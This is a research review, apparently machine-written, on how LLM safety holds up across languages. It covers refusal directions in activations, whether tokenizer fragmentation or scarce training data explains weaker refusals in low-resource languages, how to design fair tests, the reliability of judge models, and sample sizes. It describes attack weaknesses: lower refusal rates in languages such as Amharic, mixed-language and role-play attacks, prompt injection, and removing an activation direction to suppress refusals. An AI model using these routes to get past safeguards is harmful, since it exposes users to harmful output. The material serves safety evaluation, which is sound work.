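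Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. If harmful and harmless requests produce systematically different activations in a finely split language, some information about harm has survived the splitting.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this in 23 languages with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Using only the ten high-resource languages, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful and of harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction $v$, and each request then gets a score:

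$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation of the request's final token. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the lowest values in the low-resource group were far above chance.

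Removing this direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to almost zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Adding it restored many of the missing refusals in low-resource languages, although this required adding it at a higher strength. Even before these changes, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along it, so fewer reached the range in which the model normally refuses.

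This is good evidence against the strongest form of the fragmentation hypothesis, that splitting erases the harm signal. A weaker form, that splitting lowers the score just enough to prevent a refusal, is still possible. But a shortage of training text could also lower the score, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of requests may also explain part of the separation. The harmful requests came from collections built for attack research and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and style as well as in harmfulness. The experiments that removed or added the direction reduce this concern, because a direction that only captured style would be unlikely to control refusals.

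The refusal rates for the six low-resource languages provide a rough check on the role of script. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Language (script) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili (Latin) | 22.9%, 9.0% | 86.2%, 1.0% | 38.6%, 0.8% |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 43.5%, 39.8% | 66.6%, 30.4% | 20.8%, 9.8% |
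| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 4.4%, 5.4% | 72.7%, 14.4% | 9.8%, 7.0% |
| Burmese (Burmese) | 29.5%, 8.4% | 54.9%, 3.8% | 40.2%, 8.0% |
| Khmer (Khmer) | 31.1%, 7.0% | 74.3%, 5.4% | 44.8%, 5.2% |
| Sinhala (Sinhala) | 41.4%, 11.6% | 67.0%, 5.8% | 40.9%, 4.8% |

A model that recognises harm should refuse many harmful requests and few harmless ones. For Qwen, the difference between the two refusal rates averages 9 points in the Latin-script languages and 19 in the others. The averages are 61 and 60 points for Gemma, and 24 and 28 for Llama. The languages with their own scripts do no worse as a group, although tokenizers tend to split them more finely. Amharic fits the fragmentation hypothesis in Qwen and Llama, but Yoruba, which uses Latin script, has the smallest difference in Gemma and the second smallest in the other two models. This is a weak test, because only two of the languages use Latin script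 and the amount of training text varies within the group, but the results don't show the pattern that the hypothesis predicts.

A low refusal rate here also doesn't mean that the other responses were harmful. Aziz and colleagues counted only refusals, in responses of at most 128 tokens, so an irrelevant answer counts as a failure to refuse. Qwen refused harmful and harmless Amharic requests at similarly low rates, as one would expect if it understood little of either.

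### A conflicting result from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed a direction from safe to harmful requests in English, $r_{\text{en}}$, and a separate one in each African language, $r_A$. Then they calculated how much of the English direction the other language retains:

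$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_A}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The table shows the results for literal translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, the languages retain almost nothing. This includes Hausa, which is written in Latin letters, as well as Amharic. Fine splitting therefore can't be the only cause, although it may contribute in Amharic.

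A model may still represent harm in a language whose retained share is near zero. The share depends on both the length of $r_A$ and its angle to the English direction. Dividing the published shares by the published cosine similarities shows that the African-language directions are between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones. Most of the loss comes from the angle, because all but one of the pairs are close to perpendicular. The model may therefore distinguish harmful from safe Hausa requests, but along a direction that has little to do with English refusals.

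This is hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili on Qwen and Llama models. A negative share means that harmful requests score lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored higher in every language.

Differences in method could explain this disagreement. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction, which should cancel out features peculiar to English. They also chose the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect on refusals, layer 10 for Llama and 15 for Qwen, whereas the table uses layer 16 for every model. Their method probably comes closer to the signal that controls refusal, but the disagreement shows how much such results depend on the details of the method.

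Oppong and colleagues list fragmentation as a possible confounder. They suspect that in Amharic it distorts the activations before the model refuses or complies. Native speakers who read the outputs found corrupted Amharic script, most severely in Qwen's. But they also found a fluent, grammatical Swahili response from Mistral that complied with a harmful request. Mistral evidently processed that request correctly, so fragmentation is a poor explanation for its failure to refuse.

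### How token counts affect activation measures

Activation measures avoid judges and response limits, but they can still depend on the number of tokens. Some studies average the activations of all $N$ tokens in a text:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Suppose a model recognises each word only at its last token, and the other tokens add nothing. If every word is four tokens, the average signal is a quarter as strong as it would be with one token per word, although the model has understood the text equally well. The signal's direction stays the same in principle, but random variation can more easily deflect a weaker signal, so two languages will also look less similar than they are.

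Reading only the final token avoids this dilution but creates other problems. If the input ends with a formatting marker, the final token is the same in every language. If it ends with the user's text, the final token may be a whole word in English but a single byte of a character in Amharic.

The choice of layer also matters, because a model needs some of its early layers to combine pieces into words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two related models in which ByT5, which reads single bytes, needed more layers than mT5 to encode the structure of words. At a given layer, a model may have finished combining the pieces of an English request into words but not those of an Amharic one. This delay could account for some of the drop in harm scores that Aziz and colleagues measured.

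Averages of token probabilities have a similar weakness. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to begin with a stock refusal phrase. They preferred a per-token average, arguing that it corrects for differences in splitting. Amharic had the highest average of the four languages, at −1.28, compared with −1.56 for Hausa. But the total probability of a refusal phrase was only 0.18% in Amharic, the lowest of the four, and 3.57% in Hausa. The two rankings needn't agree exactly, because the total covers several phrases and the average covers only the best match. Still, a reversal this large would be expected if fine splitting added many easily predicted tokens to the Amharic phrases.

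### Controlling for web data in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) try to separate fertility from training data. They examined Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In each language, they averaged the model's activations when it answered as an ordinary assistant and when it played a character such as a soldier or an alien. The difference between the two averages is called the "assistant axis".

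The axes differ considerably between languages. Their cosine similarity to the English axis, where 1 means an identical direction, ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The axis affects safety, although it doesn't measure refusal. When the researchers pushed activations toward the assistant end during a role-play attack, the rate of clearly harmful help fell from 51% to 23%.

Yoo and colleagues average over tokens, and they recognised that fine splitting could therefore produce these differences artificially. So they ran regressions that included both fertility and each language's share of Common Crawl.

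| | Length of the axis | Similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with fertility | −0.755 | −0.875 |
| Rank correlation with web share | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Fertility, with web share controlled | not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |
| Web share, with fertility controlled | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |

After controlling for web share, fertility is no longer associated with the length of the axis, but it is still weakly associated with its direction. Simple dilution would produce the opposite pattern, since it mainly shortens the axis. The remaining association could reflect a real effect of splitting, or it could come from an imperfect control, as in the earlier example, because web share is only a proxy for Qwen's training data.

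Chinese may have influenced both results. Yoo and colleagues measured fertility in tokens per character because four of the languages don't put spaces between words. Chinese needs about a third as many characters as English for the same content, so it looks finely split by this measure even when its token premium is close to 1. It also has the longest axis of the 31 languages, and its similarity to English, 0.62, is unusually low for a high-resource language. A language with that combination weakens the link between fertility and length and strengthens the one between fertility and direction. The researchers repeated the analysis with tokens per word in the 26 languages where words are easy to count, but they report only the web share coefficients for that group.

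### Experiments that change the data or the tokenizer

Changing one factor at a time is a better way to find a cause. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) came close to doing this for training data. Models had predicted languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts, less well than languages such as English, and poor tokenization seemed a likely cause.

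The evidence that tokenization caused the difference in perplexity was weak. Tokenizers placed boundaries between meaningful word parts more often in the morphologically complex languages (66% of the time, against 53% in the others), and the number of tokens a language needed didn't predict perplexity. The difference was no longer statistically significant in models whose training data had been scaled by byte premium to give each language a similar amount of content.

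They conclude that unequal data explains the gap, which is plausible, although average perplexity was still 8% higher in the complex languages (143.6 against 132.6). The lack of correlation between token counts and perplexity is also weaker evidence than it appears, because finer splitting automatically lowers perplexity, which could hide any harm it does to the model. The study measured prediction rather than safety, so it supports the data explanation for safety only by analogy.

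*TokSuite* compares 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues gave each model about a billion parameters and used the same architecture, the same mix of data and, where tokens overlapped, the same starting values. They trained the models on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, then tested them on simple multiple-choice questions. They altered the questions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and similar changes, and measured how much accuracy fell.

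Fertility didn't explain which models lost the least accuracy. The model using the ByT5 tokenizer, which splits everything into single bytes, lost 22% of its accuracy on average, a smaller loss than nine of the other models had. The model using TokenMonster, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text, lost the least, at 17%, though it started from a lower accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because its tokenizer nearly always splits a given word the same way. If so, splitting words consistently may matter more than splitting them into fewer pieces.

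The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text. The ByT5 version trained on about 100 gigabytes, and the version with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471. The researchers trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found that equalizing the text changed accuracy on the original questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

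*TokSuite* shows that a model can cope with extremely fine splitting when it has plenty of training text. This makes it less likely that splitting alone stops a model from working in languages such as Amharic. However, *TokSuite* doesn't measure safety, and its models have had no refusal training, so it can't show whether splitting weakens refusals.

There is also evidence that tokenization can affect refusal itself. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Geh and colleagues that splitting the same text differently can weaken a model's safety training. But such unusual splits are rare in training, whereas Amharic is normally split into small pieces. The finding shows that splitting can affect safety, but not that it causes the gap between languages.

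### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary splitting and training data independently. Researchers could take a language with plenty of text, such as Hindi, and train four models that combine two tokenizers with two amounts of Hindi text. One tokenizer would have many merges for Hindi and the other almost none. These invented refusal rates for harmful Hindi requests show what each explanation predicts in its pure form:

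| Model | If splitting is the cause | If data is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse splitting, much text | 80% | 80% |
| Coarse splitting, little text | 80% | 40% |
| Fine splitting, much text | 40% | 80% |
| Fine splitting, little text | 40% | 40% |

The real result would probably lie between the two columns. For example, splitting might matter only when text is scarce, and then only the last model would have a low rate.

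Both tokenizers should treat English identically, so that the models learn the same English refusals. Filling the unused Hindi entries with tokens from a language outside the test would keep the vocabularies the same size. All four models would also need the same safety training. Training on equal amounts of text would take more computation for the finely split models, while training on equal numbers of tokens would give them less text, so a careful study would try both.

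Hindi speakers should label the responses, identifying harmful answers and deflections as well as refusals. Harmless requests would show how much general understanding each model has lost. If fine splitting reduced refusals but left understanding intact, that would strongly support the idea that it breaks the link between harm and refusal. If both fell, splitting would mainly be making the model worse at Hindi.

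A cheaper first experiment would give the existing *TokSuite* models identical refusal training and test them in Turkish and Farsi. This would vary the tokenizer while holding the languages and the mix of data fixed, but it would provide little evidence about languages with scarce data.

Another option is to change the vocabulary of a finished model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a new vocabulary reduced the average number of tokens per word in eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18, so a usefully large change is feasible. A model needs further training to use new tokens, and that training could itself change what it refuses. A second copy would therefore need the same training with the old vocabulary, as a control.

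Aziz and colleagues tested models on 572 harmful requests per language, which gives a refusal rate near 50% a margin of error of about 4 points. Two training runs of the same design may differ by more than that, so training each model several times would be more useful than adding requests.

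## What a fair comparison across languages requires

A tester may reasonably want to know how safe a product is for people who write in Amharic, or how well a model's safety training carries over from English to Amharic, but these questions need different tests. The first test covers the service as people use it, including its length limits, filters and standing instructions. The second covers the model alone, so the tester tries to give it the same content and the same room to respond in every language. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two tests estimate different probabilities, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

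### Testing the product or testing the training

| Choice | Product test | Training test |
|---|---|---|
| Response limit | The service's own limit | Scaled by the token premium, or too high to matter |
| Filters and standing instructions | On | Off |
| Requests | What people write in that language, including mixed languages and Latin spelling | The same requests in every language |
| Attempts per request | As many as the service realistically allows | The same number in every language |
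| Replies in another language | Left as they are | Counted and reported |

Suppose a company's model complies with 4% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Amharic, and the company's filter blocks half of the harmful responses in English and 90% of those in Amharic. Users then receive harmful responses to 2% of these requests in both languages, so the product is equally safe in both. Without the filter, the same model gives five times as many harmful responses in Amharic as in English. If the company reported only results for the filtered product, it would describe its service accurately but tell people who run the model without the filter very little.

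### Requirements for requests and limits

For the training test, the tester can multiply the English response limit by each language's token premium. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a limit of 512 tokens becomes about 800 in Hindi, 3,000 in Amharic and 7,000 in Santali. These figures use premiums measured on news-like sentences, and premiums measured on the model's typical responses would be better.

Scaling the limit works badly if the model switches languages. In the joint exercise by Vij and colleagues, one model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, and 62% of the responses to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. Under a limit scaled for Amharic, an English reply would have room for nearly six times as much content as an Amharic one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 languages, measures the share of replies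 in the expected language. Every multilingual test could easily do the same.

Setting one high limit on response length for all languages avoids uneven truncation. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's responses, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions of the requests. At 4,096 tokens the share fell to 0.8%, with no detectable pattern. Truncation can be uneven even among well-resourced languages, although it doesn't always change a label. A higher limit takes more computing time, but only for the responses that use it.

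Each request must also get the same number of attempts in every language, since extra attempts alone raise a success rate. Sending each request once per language achieves this with the fewest calls, and the tester can use the remaining budget for more requests. The tester also needs a rule for empty responses. Gemini returned ten in the main comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, who treated them as missing. Counting them as failures to refuse would have inflated the results by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

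A fair comparison should use two sets of requests, one parallel across languages and one written locally. Parallel requests keep the content constant, but some are harmful in one country and not in another. One prompt in the joint exercise used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test copyright protection, but the Cantonese annotator worked under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Locally written requests avoid such mistakes, but they can be easier or harder than those in another language. Translating them into English provides a baseline but requires a second round of translation.

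The joint exercise's translators kept personal names in English, along with most technical terms that had no established translation, so a premium from a standard collection would be too high for these prompts. Testers should count the tokens in their own prompts and responses and publish the resulting premiums next to the safety scores. This is the easiest requirement to meet, because the counting takes only a few minutes.

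Finally, each set of harmful requests needs a matching set of harmless ones with similar topics and wording. If a model gives irrelevant answers to both, it probably doesn't understand the language well enough for its low rate of harmful responses to count as safety. Adding harmless requests can double the number of responses, and small sets are of little use. With 50 harmless requests, Zhou and colleagues found differences between versions of −8 to +6 points, none of them statistically significant.

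They also had Gemini identify what each prompt requested, and it identified both parts of the request in 70.4% of cases. Restricting the analysis to those cases changed the two main differences from 5.3 points each to 4.6 and 6.0. This check is useful, but the requests it keeps may also be simpler. Using harmless requests avoids this problem because the tester doesn't have to discard any harmful ones.

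### Requirements for labels and judges

A fair test reports refusals, harmful responses and deflections as three separate rates. The extra category makes labelling harder. In *IndicSafeEval*, the judge's agreement with people was lower on the finer scale than with two labels, falling from 0.84 to 0.70 in Hindi and from 0.89 to 0.82 in Bengali. Testers can collect the finer labels and still publish the agreement on the two-label scale.

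Native speakers need to check the judge model in every language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu evaluated five judge models on parallel inputs in 25 languages and found a mean kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was even lower in low-resource languages.

In the joint exercise, the judge's labels differed from the human annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates don't measure the error in the safety score, because some disagreements are only about whether a harmless response was a refusal. In French, for example, the overall discrepancy was 8.3%, but the judge and the annotators agreed in 97% of tasks on whether the response was acceptable.

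The Japanese team published its full counts for one collection, with 400 responses from each of two models.

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Share of unacceptable responses the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable responses the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

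Using the judge alone would have given half the true rate for Model 1 and just over a third of it for Model 2. Correcting Model 2's rate based on Model 1's errors would roughly double it, to 5.4%, which is still too low.

The zeros in the last row are less convincing because the annotators could see which model had written each response and how the judge had labelled it. An annotator who sees that the judge flagged a response may be inclined to agree, which would hide the judge's false alarms. Zhou and colleagues hid this information from their annotators, which adds almost nothing to the cost.

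Judges can also err in opposite directions in different languages. The Farsi annotator found that the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of a response. The Kiswahili team found that the judge labelled significantly more responses as refusals than people did.

An LLM judge that is accurate on one kind of label may not be accurate on another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* cites a study of gender in which agreement between GPT-4o and people, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for one type of label and 0.03 for another.

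The last requirement is to repeat the analysis with a second metric or judge. This could mean comparing perplexity with sentence NLL for scores based on token probabilities, or refusals with harmful responses for written responses. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, one judge rated 6.4% of responses unsafe and a second rated 17.4% unsafe. But the effect under study, the increase in unsafe responses when the harmful part of a request was translated, changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Differences can therefore be much more stable than absolute rates, provided that the judges make similar errors on both sides of the comparison, which is a risky assumption for English and Amharic.

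### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is 10% in one language and 15% in another. With different, independent requests in each language, the number needed per language is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which allows a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when there is no gap, and 80% power, which means detecting a real gap four times out of five. They give $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, so the first factor is 7.85. Then

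$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 683$$

Other versions of the formula give slightly higher values, so 690 requests per language is a reasonable target. Many safety tests use about 100, which gives only a 19% chance of detecting this gap. The required number rises steeply as the difference gets smaller.

| Rates to distinguish | Requests per language |
|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | about 100 |
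| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 690 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

A test with 100 requests per language can therefore detect that a model is more than twice as unsafe in Amharic as in English, but it will usually miss smaller differences. If such a test finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the model is equally safe in both languages.

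Comparing many languages raises the target again. If a tester compares ten languages with English and divides the 5% significance level equally among the comparisons, the target rises from 690 to about 1,160.

Sending the same requests repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because a model tends to respond similarly to the same request each time. Seven responses to each of 100 requests therefore provide less information than responses to 700 different requests. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, had about 252 trials per condition and could detect differences of 10 to 13 points. It ran each configuration three times and notes that its test ignored the similarity between those runs.

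A result of zero harmful responses needs its own calculation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test of 299 prompts by producing no harmful responses. With 100 prompts, that chance is 37%. Even large tests provide little evidence about rarer harms. If a model's harm rate could be either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that the rarest categories of harm need other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

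### What pairing changes

Most multilingual tests translate the same requests into every language, so the results for any two languages can be paired by request. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different outcomes, because requests that the model refuses in both languages or carries out in both provide no evidence about which language is safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used this test to compare ten models on the same prompts, because it has more statistical power than a test that treats the rates as independent.

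If $b$ is the share of requests with a harmful response only in the first language and $c$ the share with one only in the second, the required number of requests is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}$$

In each row below, the rates are again 15% and 10%.

| Harmful only in the first language | Harmful only in the second | Harmful in both | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
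| 13.5% | 8.5% | 1.5% | about 690 |
| 8% | 3% | 7% | about 345 |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | about 160 |

The first row applies when success in one language is unrelated to success in the other, so pairing doesn't improve precision. If the same requests tend to succeed in both languages, pairing can cut the number by half or more. The tester can't know the overlap in advance, so a small pilot helps here too.

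The Korean results from the joint exercise show how clear a paired comparison can be. They concern prompt injection, in which text placed in the input is meant to override a model's earlier instructions. In 127 cases, the model's responses differed in content and the attack succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 times in Korean and 29 times in English. If the languages were equally vulnerable, the split should be close to even, but it is $(98 - 29)/\sqrt{127} = 6.1$ standard errors from even. The two models received the same prompts, so the 127 cases are not fully independent, but this is very unlikely to explain the imbalance.

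Pairing works only for parallel requests, so it excludes locally written ones that have no translation. A bad translation also invalidates a pair, because the two outcomes no longer concern the same request.

### The joint exercise and the component-translation study

The studies by Vij and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues have complementary strengths. In the joint exercise, published in January 2026, government institutes and offices from Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and each participant annotated the responses in one to three languages.

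The full set had 699 prompts per language, just above the 690 in the example. Some languages had far fewer, with 148 in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 points of those in English.

Individual categories had only 100 to 251 prompts, so differences within them are less certain. The researchers were surprised that English did worse on privacy than other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. But that category had only 148 prompts, and distinguishing 80% from 88% takes about 330 unpaired requests. The 8-point figure also compares English with the best of the other languages, which may have scored highest partly by chance. A paired analysis of the same responses would be a better test.

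Human labels are the exercise's greatest advantage over most multilingual tests. But most languages had few annotators, and the results come from a single run per language. The main score, acceptability, also sometimes counts a model's failure to understand a prompt as safe behavior. In one French example, the model misread a coded question that it had been instructed not to answer, and its irrelevant response counted as acceptable. The participants added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for such cases, and they recommend more detailed labels in future.

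Token limits may have affected some results. The Cantonese annotator saw responses that ended abruptly and warned that this could make the evaluation less reliable. Vij and colleagues give no figures for the limits they used.

The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues had far tighter controls and a much narrower subject. They divided each request into the instruction to the model and the harmful content, then translated one or both parts into Chinese or Spanish, leaving the rest in English. This let them test whether it matters which part of a request is in another language, which cannot be tested with ordinary translated benchmarks.

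For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, refusal rates differed by about 5.3 points in three of the four comparisons, but none of these differences was significant after correction for six tests. Mistral Small 4's refusal rates differed by 13.7 points in Spanish, which remained significant after a stricter correction, while GPT-5.4-mini's differed by less than 2 points. Two tests of "English mixed with Spanish" could therefore give quite different results, so tests with mixed-language prompts should report which parts are in which language.

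The controls reduced coverage. Of 300 sampled requests, 190 passed the checks on wording and meaning. No copyright requests remained, and only 3 of 20 about chemical or biological harm did. The final sample may therefore be unrepresentative of the original collections, and no human validated the automatic checks used to produce it.

The study also reports refusals and unsafe responses separately, but its definition of refusal includes deflections. A high refusal rate could therefore include some confused responses, although this is less likely in Chinese and Spanish than in Amharic. Two annotators checked 185 responses and agreed with the primary judge on refusals in 182 of them. They found only 15 unsafe responses and disagreed with six of the 20 unsafe labels the judge had given. The audit covered five or six responses for each of 36 combinations of model and prompt version, which is too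 few to estimate the judge's errors separately for each language.

### What developers publish

A published score can leave out much of the detail of the testing behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes tests of harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but gives one overall figure for all seven languages.

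| Claude Fable 5.1, all languages combined | Model without standing instructions | With the consumer app's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

The two columns roughly correspond to the two questions at the start of this section. The second column is not a complete product test, because it leaves out other safeguards Anthropic applies in its live services.

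An overall rate can hide large differences between languages. If the requests were split evenly among the seven languages, the 5.33% of responses that were not harmless could mean 5.33% in every language, or about 37% in one and none in the other six. The second case is extreme, but it is consistent with the published figure. *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the differences between the same seven languages as minimal. Publishing the seven rates would show whether that is also true of the newer model.

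The choice of languages matters too. None of the seven is among the low-resource African or Asian languages where other studies found the largest gaps. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page already gives general ability scores for some of these languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, with Yoruba scores between 87.0% and 98.5%. It also gives the number of questions left out of the scores because a safety filter blocked them or the model didn't answer. A table of safety results could use the same format.

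Reporting safety by language seems to be voluntary under the main rules for frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to state which languages a new model supports, but not to report a safety result for each. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers are expected to evaluate severe risks and apparently choose the test languages themselves. Anthropic's card lists both among the rules its compliance framework covers. Requiring separate results for every supported language would be expensive for models that handle dozens. Requiring developers to list the languages they tested, with the number of requests and the rate in each, would cost almost nothing, because they must already have those figures to calculate the overall rate.

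### Objections

No translation is exactly equivalent to its original, so wording could always contribute to a gap between languages, but a fair comparison only needs translation errors to be small relative to that gap. For *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a person proofread 100 machine-translated prompts in each language and agreed with about 97% of them. If the remaining 3% were useless as tests, they could change an attack success rate by at most 3 points, which would matter for a gap of 2 points but hardly at all for a gap of 20. For subtler differences, testers can commission a second independent translation and see whether the gap remains.

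Removing awkward translations is less reliable, because it can remove far more requests in one language than in another. Zhou and colleagues found that a stricter threshold for natural wording would have kept 95% of one version of their prompts and 44% of another. If a request's translation is too awkward to keep in one language, the tester should drop that request from all of them, although this makes the remaining set less varied.

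The amount of labelling work is a more serious objection. Having two people label 700 responses in each of ten languages means 14,000 labels, or about 230 hours of work at one minute each. Longer responses would take more time, and reading harmful material is unpleasant. Testers can reduce the work by labelling only a sample. *IndicSafe* had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses, 5% of the total, or an average of 250 for each of its 12 languages. *IndicSafeEval* used 100 per language.

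A purely random sample is inefficient when harmful responses are rare. If 10% of responses are harmful, a sample of 200 contains about 20 of them, and an estimate that the judge catches 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. A better method is to label every response that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results accordingly. Checking only the flagged responses would save more time but miss the most important errors. In the Japanese data for Model 1, it would have confirmed all 41 flags and found none of the 40 unacceptable responses that the judge had passed.

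Equal token counts would not produce equal understanding or equally good judges, since a shortage of training text can weaken both. Adjusting the response limit removes one source of distortion, and the harmless requests and human labels are meant to detect the others.

Sometimes no adjustment can make the comparison fair. If a model gives irrelevant answers to 60% of harmless Amharic requests, the tester should report that its Amharic and English rates aren't comparable, and repeat the test on each new version of the model. A version that handles Amharic better may carry out harmful requests that earlier ones misinterpreted.
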